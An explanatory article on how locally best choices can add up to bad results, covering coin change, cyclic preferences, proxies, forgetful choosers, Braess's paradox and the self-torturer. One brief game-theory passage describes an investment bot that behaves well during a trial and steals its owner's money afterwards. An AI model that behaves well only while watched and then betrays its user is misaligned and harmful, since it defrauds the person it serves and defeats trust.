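# When locally best choices add up to a bad result: cyclic preferences, proxies and remedies

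## What it means for a choice to be locally best

Decision theory is the study of how people's choices should follow from what they want and believe. Much of it deals with single choices, but many decisions come in series, as when people pay a bill coin by coin, build a career job by job, or adjust a budget every year. Someone who takes the best available option at every step can still end up worse off than if they had chosen differently. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have studied how this happens, when it cannot happen and what a chooser can do about it.

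Paying with the largest coin that fits at each step can take more coins than necessary. If a country mints coins of 1, 3 and 4, a shopper who owes 6 and uses this method puts down a 4, which leaves 2, and must then add two 1s. That makes three coins, when two 3s would have been enough. Kozen and Zaks (1991) use this example in *Optimal Bounds for the Change-Making Problem*, and they also give a family of coin systems in which the number of wasted coins grows without limit. With coins of 1, 10 and 11, a shopper who uses this method pays 20 with an 11 and nine 1s, ten coins in all, when two 10s would have been enough. With American coins, the method always uses the fewest coins possible.

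After the shopper put down the 4, only 1s fitted, so none of the later choices could be a mistake. The whole loss came from the first coin, though nothing looked wrong when the shopper chose it.

| First coin | Left to pay | Fewest coins possible in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |

Going by what is left to pay, the 4 is the best start. Going by the total number of coins, the 3 is.

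### Options, preferences and steps

An option is something the chooser could do at a given moment. *Preferences* (Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff, 2006), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that a preference is a particular person's judgment of one option against another, not a judgment that either is good. The basic relation is "at least as good as". A person prefers A to B if they consider A at least as good as B but don't consider B at least as good as A. If they consider each at least as good as the other, they are indifferent.

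Some economists have treated a preference as simply what a person chooses, an approach known as revealed preference theory. Every choice is then the preferred one by definition, so saying that someone chose well at each step is uninformative. Most philosophers and decision theorists, as Steele and Stefánsson report in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. The second sense is the one needed here.

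A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Someone who prefers job A to job B, job B to job C, and job C to job A has intransitive preferences. Preferences that form a loop like this are also called cyclic.

A utility function gives each option a number, with a higher number for a preferred option and equal numbers for options the person is indifferent between. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are transitive and complete, meaning that the person can compare every pair. A loop like the one among the three jobs rules it out, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which would make A's number higher than itself. Only the order of the numbers matters in this simplest kind of utility function, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 for three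 holidays carry the same information as scores of 1, 2 and 900.

A step is one choice in a series, made from the options open at that moment, and it may change which options come later. A course is a complete sequence of steps. If the order of the coins counts, the shopper who owes 6 has nine possible courses, and only one of them uses two coins.

A step is locally best if the option taken is at least as good as every other option at that step, by the standard the chooser applies there. A result is globally best if it is at least as good as the result of every other course the chooser could have followed from the start. Whether a step is locally best therefore depends on the chooser's standard. The shopper judged each coin by how little it left to pay, and by that standard the 4 was the best coin.

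A policy is a rule, fixed in advance, for what to do in every situation that may arise. Someone who chooses step by step can still be following a policy. "Take the largest coin that fits" is one, because it determines the next coin for every sum, and so is "with 6 left, take a 3; otherwise take the largest coin that fits". The two are equally easy to follow, but a shopper can think of the first while looking only at the next coin, and has to compare complete payments to find the second.

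### The pattern, and what it is not

Locally best choices add up to a bad result when a chooser takes a locally best option at every step, but another course open from the start would have led to a result the chooser judges better. The judgment has to be the chooser's own, because if an onlooker's were enough, any difference in taste would count as a failure.

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou calls such cases dynamic choice problems. *Dynamic Choice* (2007, revised May 2025), Andreou's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes them a little more loosely than the statement above, as cases in which a series of choices serves a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to serving them. These are large-scale, ongoing concerns, such as a decent retirement, and the person has to stay answerable to them throughout. Andreou leaves aside people who change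 so deeply over the years that no such concern survives. They might be bound to choose inconsistently, but there would be no lasting point of view from which to call the result a failure.

A disappointing result can also have more ordinary causes, such as bad luck. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a traveller who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and who finds a holiday in Bangkok exactly as attractive as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If the chance of Cardiff rises to 4/5, the traveller should take the lottery over Bangkok. One time in five, the traveller will end up in Amsterdam and wish they had chosen Bangkok. The choice was still right, since nobody could have known how the draw would go. So where chance plays a part, the fair way to compare options is by their prospects when the choice is made.

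Ignorance is another. People often lack information about what their options will bring, but Andreou points out that choosing well over time can be extremely hard even when they have it. The coin case is borderline. The shopper knows the coins and the sum, which is all the problem requires, but does not work out what the first coin commits them to.

The pattern does not depend on compulsion either. Andreou argues that many people who follow a harmful course take each step voluntarily, for some benefit, and with a correct understanding of what that step will do. This differs from the familiar picture of addiction, in which cravings overwhelm a person's power to decide. The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman give an example that involves no craving, in which someone takes a break from an important memo to surf the web. At every second, they are right to think that one more second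 of surfing will not stop them finishing the memo, but if they surf for long enough, they will not finish it.

Weakness of will is harder to separate from the pattern of locally best choices adding up to a bad result. In the traditional sense, a weak-willed person acts against their own better judgement. The web surfer does not, at least at any particular second, because they judge that one more second does no harm and act accordingly. But Richard Holton proposed in 1999 that weakness of will is acting irresolutely, which makes the distinction less clear. Sarah Stroud has argued that some procrastination fits neither description. Andreou grants that a person with a dynamic choice problem can often be described as not resolute enough. Such people control the present act, which follows their preferences or their evaluation of the options, but they lack enough control to run a whole stretch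 of life well. The pattern therefore seems able to occur without weakness of will in the traditional sense, though it may well overlap with weakness of will in Holton's sense.

### Worse than what?

The result of locally best choices can be worse than what the best available course would have produced, which is the weak form of the failure, or worse than the situation the chooser started from, which is the strong form.

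In the weak form, the result is worse than that of another option available from the start. The shopper fails in this way, since they paid the bill but could have done so with one coin fewer. In the strong form, the chooser ends up worse off than at the start, although they could have stayed there. This can happen to the self-torturer imagined by the philosopher Warren Quinn, who is paid to raise an electric current by steps too small to feel and can end up in such pain that they would gladly give back all the money to return to zero.

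Both comparisons appear in the literature, sometimes in the same work. In a money pump, a person with cyclic preferences accepts a series of trades, preferring each one when it is offered, and ends up with the original holding and less money. Steele and Stefánsson use the strong form in their encyclopedia entry when they describe this person as clearly worse off, by the person's own standards, than in the original situation. They use the weak form when they discuss longer series of decisions, where a "self-defeating" choice is one that is worse than another strategy the person might have chosen.

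The condition that staying put was possible is necessary. A tenant whose building burns down ends the week worse off whatever they decide, so the loss doesn't show that they chose badly. The condition also means that every strong failure is also a weak one, because doing nothing was an available option. Not every weak failure is a strong one, as the coins show.

When preferences are cyclic, every available outcome can be bad in the weak sense that another option would have been better. Suppose a person prefers job A to B, B to C and C to A, and all three jobs are open at the start. Whichever job they end up in, they would rather have had another. No job is globally best, so even a perfect planner fails the weak test, and failing it doesn't show how well the planner chose at each step. The strong form, in which a person ends up worse off than where they started, is more informative here. Anyone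 can avoid that result by staying where they are, so a person who ends up with it has lost something they could have kept.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

So far "better" has meant better by the chooser's own preferences. Often, though, the chooser optimises a proxy, a measure that stands in for the goal and is easier to observe. For example, a school that wants its pupils to understand mathematics cannot observe understanding directly, so it uses test scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal. Scores can rise because pupils understand more (G) or because they have become better at sitting that particular test (ξ), and the school cannot tell which from the scores alone.

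Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. It is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary economics in 1975. Keith Hoskin reworded it in 1996, and Marilyn Strathern made it widely known in 1997.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on risks to civilisation that includes a discussion of proxies, argues that a correlation between a proxy and a goal does not establish that maximising one will maximise the other. For example, pupils who understood more may well have scored higher on a test before anyone taught to it. That is some evidence that the test is a good measure of understanding, but much weaker evidence that it is a good target. The paper adds that not every proxy becomes harmful, and that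 pushing harder on one does not always reduce the true goal.

### Three places where the fault may lie

The pattern describes a symptom. The steps look fine and the result is poor, and that alone does not tell us what went wrong.

The chooser may be valuing steps without regard to what follows, as the shopper did. The shopper's preference for two coins over three was sound and never changed. The error was to judge the 4 by the sum it left rather than by the number of coins that sum would take. Judging each coin by the last column of the table removes the problem without any change in preference.

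Looking ahead does not help in that way if the preferences do not form a ranking. No set of numbers fits the preferences of someone with the loop of three jobs, so nobody could fill in the last column. A gap in preferences, where a person finds neither of two options better but does not find them equal either, can also cause trouble. So can a change of preference along the way, because a different ranking then guides the later steps.

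The standard may also differ from the real goal, in which case a choice can turn out badly even if the ranking is complete and the planning flawless. Suppose the shopper wants to carry as little metal as possible to the shop, and counts coins only as a stand-in for weight. Suppose also that the 3 weighs 10 grams, while the 1 and the 4 weigh 5 grams each. The two-coin payment then weighs 20 grams. The lightest way to pay 6 is 4, 1 and 1, which weighs 15 grams and takes less thought to find, so better planning has left the shopper carrying 5 grams more.

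## When step-by-step choice reaches the best overall result

The shopper who paid 6 with three coins had a clear goal and could rank every outcome. From here on, we assume that the chooser's goal is fixed and correct and that their preferences are transitive. Even then, locally best choices can add up to a bad result. Whether they do depends on how the chooser values each step, how the options fit together, what the chooser remembers, and whether other people's choices affect the result.

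### Looking ahead

In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman worked out a general way to judge a step by what can follow from it. Call the chooser's situation before a step the state, s. An action a brings an immediate reward r(s,a) and leads to a new state s′. The value of a state, V(s), is the largest total reward the chooser can still collect from there, and it obeys the equation

V(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + V(s′)].

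The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the value of the state that action leads to. A state with nothing left to decide has value 0.

For the shopper with coins of 1, 3 and 4, the state is the sum left to pay, and each coin used gives a reward of −1. The shopper can calculate the values of the smallest sums first and work upwards, because the value of each sum depends only on the values of smaller sums.

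| Sum left | Pay a 1 | Pay a 3 | Pay a 4 | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | | | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | | | −2 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | | −1 |
| 4 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −2 |
| 6 | −3 | −2 | −3 | −2 |

For example, with 6 left, paying a 3 uses one coin and leaves 3, which takes one more coin. The entry for paying a 3 is therefore −2, the best in that row. The shopper pays a 3, looks up the row for 3, and pays another 3.

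No other course can do better. The first step a of any complete course from s brings a reward r(s,a) and leads to a state s′. The rest of the course can bring at most V(s′), because that is the most anyone can collect from s′. The whole course therefore brings at most r(s,a) + V(s′), and V(s) is the largest of these sums. So locally best steps always lead to a globally best result if the chooser values each step together with its best continuation, but not necessarily if they count only its immediate reward. In the coin case, the immediate reward can't guide the choice, because it is −1 for every coin.

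This method also saves a lot of work. The shopper has nine possible courses for a sum of 6 and 7,921 for a sum of 20, but a table for 20 needs only 20 rows. The method extends easily to steps with uncertain outcomes, by replacing V(s′) with the average value of the states a step could lead to.

However, the state must include everything that matters for later steps. Suppose the shopper insists on using at least two kinds of coin. With 3 left to pay, they should put down a 3 if they have paid only 1s so far, but three 1s if they have already paid a 3. The sum left is no longer enough to decide what to do, so the shopper would go wrong by following the table above. They can fix the table by recording the kinds of coin used as well as the sum, but this makes it longer.

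### When the immediate gain is enough

A greedy procedure takes whatever adds most at each step and never reverses a choice. For some problems, it still always finds the best overall result.

Suppose each item has a positive weight, a rule determines which sets of items are permissible, and the aim is to find a permissible set with the greatest total weight. The permissible sets form a matroid if they include the empty set and meet two conditions. First, any part of a permissible set is also permissible. Second, if one permissible set has more items than another, some item from the larger set can be added to the smaller one to form another permissible set. By the Rado–Edmonds theorem, the greedy procedure always finds a heaviest permissible set when the permissible sets form a matroid. If they meet the first condition but not the second, the greedy procedure fails for some choice of weights.

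For example, a council wants to connect four towns without building any loops. A road from A to B would bring a benefit of 9, B to C 8, A to C 7, and C to D 3. A greedy council considers the roads in order of benefit, highest first. It builds the roads worth 9 and 8, skips the road from A to C because it would close a loop, and builds the one worth 3. The total is 20, and no loop-free set of roads has a higher total.

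Suppose another set outweighs the greedy one, and both are listed from heaviest item to lightest. At some position, the other set's item must be heavier than the greedy item. The other set's items up to and including that position outnumber the items the greedy procedure had taken before it, so by the second condition one of them could have joined those items. That item is also heavier than the one the procedure took next. This contradicts the rule that the procedure always takes the heaviest item it can, so no set outweighs the greedy one.

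Suppose a manager must assign two workers to two jobs, one each. Ann would produce 10 at job 1 and 9 at job 2, while Ben would produce 9 at job 1 and 1 at job 2. A greedy manager gives Ann job 1, which leaves Ben with job 2, for a total of 11. The other assignment produces 18. The second condition fails here. Once Ann has job 1, the manager can't add either part of the better assignment, because Ann is busy and job 1 is taken. If Ann produced 20 at job 1, the greedy choice would be right. A greedy procedure can therefore succeed outside matroids for some sets of numbers, as it does with American coins.

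Many choices are a matter of degree, such as how much to spend or how hard to push. If the quality of the result is a concave function of the choice, any local peak is also the global peak. A function is concave if its graph never dips below the straight line between any two of its points. If there were a point higher than a local peak, the straight line from the peak to that point would rise from the start. The graph lies on or above that line, so there would be higher points right next to the peak, which is a contradiction. This argument assumes that every point on the line is an available option. For example, the function 25 − (x − 5)² has its only peak at x = 5, and anyone who keeps moving uphill will get there. If a function has two peaks of different heights, it is not concave, and moving uphill may lead to the lower one.

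Even concavity is not enough if the chooser can adjust only one thing at a time. If a workshop makes x left shoes and y right shoes, the number of pairs it can sell is the smaller of the two numbers, a concave function of x and y. With 10 of each, an extra left shoe adds no pairs and neither does an extra right shoe, so a manager who tries one change at a time will stop there. But this is not a local peak, because making one more of each would add a pair.

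For some problems, the greedy procedure can miss the best result but never falls far short of it. Suppose a company can put up two of three radio masts. West would reach six villages, East would reach six others, and Centre would reach three of West's villages and three of East's. Each mast alone reaches six villages, so Centre is a locally best first choice. Either of the others then adds only three villages, for a total of 9, while West and East together would reach 12.

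The number of villages reached is a submodular function, meaning it has diminishing returns. A mast adds no more to a larger set of masts than to a smaller set contained in it. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that if a function is submodular, starts at zero and never falls as items are added, a greedy choice of k items achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. At each step, adding all k items of the best set would close the gap between the present value and the best one, so because of diminishing returns, at least one of those items would close at least 1/k of the gap by itself. The greedy choice does at least as well as that item, so after k choices the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best value, which is always below 1/e. For two masts the guarantee is 3/4 of the best value, which is exactly what the company got.

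The guarantee fails when items are useful only together. Suppose a padlock and its key are worth nothing apart and 100 together, and two sweets are worth 1 each. A greedy chooser who may take two items takes the sweets and ends up with 2 out of a possible 100.

### Choosing without memory

Looking ahead helps only if the chooser knows which state they are in. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who sits in a bar, planning the trip home by highway. The second exit leads home, with a payoff of 4. The first leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0, and passing both leads to a motel, with a payoff of 1. The driver is absent-minded, and at an intersection cannot tell which one it is or remember having passed another.

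With a working memory, the driver would pass the first exit, take the second and get 4. The absent-minded driver has to follow the same rule at both. Always exiting pays 0, and never exiting pays 1. But the driver can also leave it to chance, exiting with probability q at each intersection. They then get home with probability q(1 − q) and reach the motel with probability (1 − q)², so the expected payoff is

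4q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = (1 − q)(1 + 3q).

This is highest at q = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each intersection is nearly as good, at 1.25.

The puzzle begins when the driver reconsiders on the road. Suppose they rule out randomising and decide in the bar never to exit, which is the better of the two remaining policies. When they reach an intersection, they reason that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems to give 2 on average, against 1 for carrying on to the motel. The driver's preferences have not changed, and the driver has learned nothing new, since they knew in the bar that they would reach an intersection. Yet a driver who always acts on this reasoning will leave at the first exit and get 0.

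Randomising does not remove the conflict. Under the best policy, a driver passes the first exit two times in three, so three out of five arrivals at an intersection are at the first one. If the driver assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first intersection and chooses a new exit probability for this intersection and any later one, the best choice is 2/3. Its expected payoff is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping the original policy. But a driver who exits with probability 2/3 from the start gets only 1 on average.

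The driver may instead reconsider only the present choice and assume that they will exit with probability 1/3 at the other intersection whatever they do now. Exiting and continuing then both have an expected payoff of 1.6, so the driver has no reason to depart from the policy. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a best policy always passes this test.

Other theorists doubted that there was a paradox at all. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that planning and acting involve different considerations, but find no inconsistency between the two. Itzhak Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that theorists should describe such problems so that nobody faces two indistinguishable choices along one path. Piccione and Rubinstein replied to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), where they classify Gilboa's approach as treating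 the driver as two agents, each taking the other's behaviour as given. Their original paper had left the resolution open, although they called commitment to the policy that is best in advance "obviously the normative rule of behavior". The payoffs support that rule for this driver, though not necessarily in general.

A more serious weakness of reconsidering one choice at a time is that bad policies can pass the test too. Suppose a forgetful driver meets two identical junctions and can take road A or road B at each. Taking A twice gives a payoff of 2, taking B twice gives 1, and taking one of each gives 0. If the policy is "always B", switching to A at only one junction lowers the payoff from 1 to 0. "Always B" therefore passes the test, although "always A" would give twice the payoff. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a case of this kind, in which a person forgets their first move and cannot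 improve an inferior pair of moves by changing only one of them.

Changing the habit gradually does not help this driver either. If they take A with probability q at each junction, their expected payoff is 2q² + (1 − q)². As q rises from 0, this falls from 1 to a low of 2/3 at q = 1/3, and returns to 1 only at q = 2/3. "Always B" is therefore the lower of two local maxima, whereas the absent-minded driver's payoff is a concave function of q and has only one maximum.

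*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) shows that any polynomial, however many local maxima it has, can be the expected payoff of some forgetful chooser. The polynomial's variables are the probabilities of the chooser's actions.

The driver at the two junctions avoids this problem if they can remember taking A at the first junction. They then take A again at the second, so at the first junction A is worth 2 and B only 1. If a chooser remembers everything they knew and did, a policy is best overall when no change at a single decision point, judged from that point, would improve it. Piccione and Rubinstein describe this as the "no single improvement" property.

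The check has to include decision points that the policy never reaches. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, give an example in which turning left twice is best, but a person with perfect memory plans to turn right at the start, and also to turn right if they ever find themselves past an initial left. Starting with a left turn looks unwise because the planned second turn is a mistake, and correcting that mistake doesn't change the person's expected payoff because they never start with a left turn. Bellman's method avoids this problem because it values every state by its best continuation, including states the person will not visit.

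A forgetful driver who cannot tell the two junctions apart might also reason that they will make the same choice at both. The driver then expects 2 from A and 1 from B, and so takes A. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, in which the present choice is evidence about the other one. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of the present choice matter, so the driver holds the choice at the other junction fixed.

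The evidential reasoning solves the problem of the two junctions but not every problem of this kind. Tewolde and colleagues give an example with two decision points that the chooser can tell apart. At the first, the chooser goes left, right or down the centre, and may face this choice twice without knowing it. At the second, they choose X or Y. If l and r are the probabilities of left and right, and x and y those of X and Y, the expected payoff is 5lrx + ry. Always going right and choosing Y pays 1, and the chooser can't improve on this by changing what they do at only one of the decision points. But going left or right with equal probability and choosing X pays 5/4. To find that policy, the chooser has to change both choices at once, like the workshop with its shoes.

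Forgetting can therefore put the best result out of reach, and it can also make a poor policy look as good as any other. Berker and colleagues measure the first effect by the value of recall, which is the best expected payoff with perfect memory divided by the best without it. For the absent-minded driver this is 4 divided by 4/3, or 3. For the driver at the two junctions it is 1, because "always A" has an expected payoff of 2 with or without memory, so the whole loss from "always B" comes from choosing one junction at a time. The value of recall can be very large. In an example from Berker and colleagues, Lenny must choose left for the first half of n rounds and right for the second half, but his memory is wiped after every round. With memory he would always succeed, but without it he can do no better than toss a coin each round, which succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, or less than one in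 a thousand for ten rounds.

Even when a good policy exists, it may be hard to find. A computer can efficiently find the best policy for a single chooser with perfect recall, but without perfect recall the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested several algorithms on 61 such problems. A commercial solver that guarantees the best answer failed on all but tiny ones. The researchers therefore settled for policies that the chooser cannot improve by deviating "just this one time", a standard that "always B" meets.

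### When several people choose

A forgetful person is much like a team whose members cannot talk to each other, and game theorists often model such a team as one forgetful person. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a footballer who picks a side for a penalty before the whistle and again just before the kick, having forgotten the first choice. The shot can succeed only if the two choices match. If she picks at random both times to keep the goalkeeper guessing, her choices fail to match half the time, as the choices of two teammates might. Both of her choices serve the same goal, whereas people who share a road each want to get home quickly themselves, which creates a different problem.

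In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess described how a new road can slow down everyone in a network. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, either through North or through South. The roads from Start to North and from South to End are narrow, and each takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it. The roads from North to End and from Start to South are wide, and each takes 45 minutes regardless of traffic. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes, and nobody can save time by changing route.

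Then the authorities open a link from North to South that takes no time to cross. A driver can now use both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 drivers on it, and a wide one always takes 45. So every driver does best to use both narrow roads, whatever the others do. When they all do so, each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would take 85.

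Each driver who switches to the link shortens their own trip, by about 25 minutes for the first driver and 5 for the last. But once all 4,000 have switched, everyone's trip is 15 minutes longer than before the link opened. The loss comes from the delay drivers cause each other. When all 4,000 are on the narrow roads, a driver who moves from one narrow road to a wide one loses 5 minutes but saves the others about 40 minutes in total.

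The link would slightly shorten the average trip, to about 64.7 minutes, if exactly 500 drivers used it. Those drivers would take 45 minutes and everyone else 67.5. But then each of the other 3,500 drivers could save 22.5 minutes by using the link too.

A choice can be local to a moment or to a person. The shopper's choice was local to a moment, and they could have reached the best result alone by planning the whole payment. In the traffic example, each choice is local to a person. However far ahead a driver plans, the trip still takes 80 minutes, because no driver can bring it back to 65 alone. Each driver already makes the best choice given what the others do, so none of them makes the shopper's mistake. The failure is the group's, and the group could do better only if many drivers changed together, perhaps because of an agreement, a toll or a barrier across the link. Groups that decide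 by vote can have a different problem, since majority preferences may form a cycle, but there is no cycle among these drivers because they all want the same thing for themselves.

The two cases still share some mathematics. Economists measure losses like the drivers' with the price of anarchy, which compares the result of separate choices with the best result the group could reach. For the drivers it is 80 divided by 64.7, or about 1.24. Berker and colleagues apply this measure to one forgetful person by treating each decision point as a separate player. By this measure, the driver who always takes B falls short of the best possible result by a factor of 2.

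A single person who plans well cannot lose by gaining an option or a better memory, because they can ignore it. When several people are involved, such a gain can leave them all worse off, as the link did for the drivers. Berker and colleagues give an example with memory, which they compare to Braess's paradox. Alice is considering an investment bot that starts with a free trial and then gets access to her money. If the bot cannot remember whether the trial is over, trying to steal is risky, since Alice may catch it while there is nothing to take. She can therefore trust it, and both of them gain. If the bot can remember, it will behave well during the trial and steal the money afterwards. Alice can foresee this, so she declines the trial, and both are worse off than if the bot could not remember.

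## How pairwise preferences come to form a cycle

The shopper and the drivers could rank every outcome from best to worst. But a person's preferences between pairs of options may each look sensible and still form a loop together.

### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994, first published in 1990), Warren Quinn imagines a person who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through the body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and starts at 0. Each week the self-torturer may leave the dial alone or turn it up by one setting, and each increase pays him $10,000. He can never turn it back down. At the start of each week he may try out any of the settings, after which the dial returns to where it was, so he knows how they feel before he chooses.

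The current rises so little at each turn that he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. But he can feel the difference between settings that are far apart, and the highest ones are so painful that he would gladly give up his whole fortune to return to 0. The pain at 1,000 need not be extreme for this to be plausible because, as White (2015) points out in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, it will last for the rest of his life.

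The self-torturer prefers setting 1 to setting 0, because he feels no worse and has $10,000 more. For the same reason he prefers 2 to 1, 3 to 2, and so on up to 1,000 over 999. If his preferences were transitive, he would also have to prefer 2 to 0, then 3 to 0, and eventually 1,000 to 0. But he prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences form a cycle.

If he follows his preference between the two settings open to him each week, he turns the dial every time. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give up all the money to escape it. Each turn was locally best by his own standard, yet he is worse off than at the start, where he could have stayed. He was not misinformed, and his preferences never changed.

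This long loop may contain a much shorter one. Suppose he can compare every setting with 0 and is never indifferent. He prefers 1 to 0 but 0 to 1,000, so there is a first setting that he likes less than 0. If it is 400, he prefers 399 to 0, 400 to 399, and 0 to 400, which is a loop of three. But such a sharp boundary in anyone's preferences is hard to believe. More likely, he can't say whether the money makes up for the pain across a wide range of settings. The long loop remains even then, because it depends only on the comparisons between neighbouring settings and the one between 0 and 1,000.

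Quinn thought that most of us are like the self-torturer in one way or another, since we like to eat but also care about our appearance. White describes passing a doughnut shop on the way to the train and thinking that one doughnut would make practically no difference to weight, health or bank balance. This is true however many doughnuts White has already eaten, so it seems just as good a reason to buy one the next day.

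### Can all the neighbouring settings feel the same?

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, argue that Quinn's description contains a contradiction. They imagine that the self-torturer writes down how she feels at each setting, in words such as "no discomfort" or "mild pain". Her answers may vary at a single setting, so each setting has a probability for each level of pain. If these probabilities never changed from one setting to the next, they would be the same at 1,000 as at 0, and she would feel no discomfort at 1,000. At least one turn of the dial must therefore change how she is likely to feel.

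The argument works however small the steps are and however poorly Alice can tell one from the next. Voorhoeve and Binmore compare her to a meter that registers only whole kilovolts. If the voltage rises slowly from zero, some tiny increase must change the reading from 0 to 1, even though the meter is crude.

Alice might still be unable to tell any two neighbouring settings apart by switching between them, because what she feels may depend on what she felt just before. Suppose when she comes straight from 0, she reports "very great pain" 49% of the time at setting 750 and 51% of the time at 751. If she switches between 750 and 751, she may report it half the time at both, so her test would not reveal the difference between them.

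So at least one turn must make Alice feel worse, but her preferences can still form a cycle. In 1996 Erik Carlson described a version in which some turns increase the pain, but so slightly that $10,000 seems well worth it. In Voorhoeve and Binmore's example, setting 10 brings slight discomfort 18% of the time and a total of $100,000, while setting 11 brings slight discomfort 19% of the time and a total of $110,000. Many people would choose setting 11.

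Alice accepts each of these trades but rejects all of them together, and this needs explaining. Suppose she priced the extra pain from each turn at less than $10,000. If the prices simply added up, the total would be less than $10 million, and setting 1,000 would be worth it to her. She thinks it is not, so either she prices the pain from some turns at more than $10,000 or she is not weighing pain against money in this way.

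### Ignoring small differences

Voorhoeve and Binmore think she is not. They explain her choices by a procedure, studied by the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which people compare options one dimension at a time. In Rubinstein's version, people first check whether one option is better on every dimension and, if so, choose it. Otherwise, they look for a dimension on which the options are similar. If there is only one such dimension, they ignore it and decide by the other. If this doesn't settle the choice, they use another criterion.

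Voorhoeve and Binmore adapt an example from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) that shows how this can produce a cycle. An employer compares three job applicants and treats two scores as similar if they differ by no more than 1.

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 6 |
| y | 3 | 4 |
| z | 4 | 2 |

No applicant is better than another on both counts. Applicants x and y have similar intelligence scores but not similar experience scores, so the employer goes by experience and chooses x. For the same reason, the employer chooses y over z. But x and z differ by more than 1 on both counts. Suppose the employer decides such cases by intelligence, which they consider more important. They then choose z over x, so the three preferences form a cycle.

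The loop of three jobs can arise in much the same way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, job A is very stimulating but badly paid, job B is somewhat stimulating and decently paid, and job C is dull but very well paid. Jay prefers A to B and B to C because neither difference in pay seems large enough to give up the more stimulating job. But the difference in pay between A and C does seem large enough, so he prefers C to A.

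Alice finds the pain at neighbouring settings similar and the money different, so she ignores the pain and turns the dial up. When she compares 0 with 1,000, the pain is no longer similar, and it decides her choice. She never has to judge whether the extra pain is worth $10,000, because she compares only pain with pain and money with money. Voorhoeve and Binmore acknowledge that by setting 990, when she has $9.9 million, another $10,000 may seem a small difference too. Larger payments at the higher settings would fix this.

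Tversky gives a more ordinary example. A man sets out to buy the simplest version of a compact car for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, which raises the price to $2,167, and the difference seems negligible next to the price of the car. A radio for $47 and power brakes for $64 seem negligible too. After several more extras the price is $2,593, and the buyer may now prefer the simplest car, because he does not think all the extras together are worth $504.

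Tversky also showed that a loop can arise even if a person ignores no differences. Suppose the employer gives a 1-point difference in intelligence a weight of 1 but a 2-point difference a weight of 4, because large differences seem disproportionately important. Each unit of experience has a weight of 0.75. Then x beats y by 1.5 to 1, and y beats z by the same margin, but z beats x by 4 to 3. Tversky proved that when people add up weighted differences on three or more dimensions, their preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if every difference counts in proportion to its size.

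An employer who gives each applicant a total score and always prefers the higher one can't end up in a loop, because the scores put all the applicants in a single order. A loop becomes possible when the weight the employer gives a quality depends on which two applicants are being compared. In *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, Klimenko (2015) identifies two conditions that produce such preferences, the use of several criteria and an imperfect ability to tell cases apart. Both are common, which suggests that loops might be too.

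### Tversky's experiment

Tversky tested this with five gambles. As the chance of winning rises, the prize falls, but the average winnings rise.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble's card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as a black sector on a disc. Tversky expected some people to overlook the small differences in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to prefer e to a because e offered a much better chance of winning.

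He invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session and kept the eight whose choices already tended this way, meaning that they preferred the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and preferred e to a. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose between the gambles in each pair a total of 20 times. He mixed in other gambles so that they would not remember their earlier answers. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

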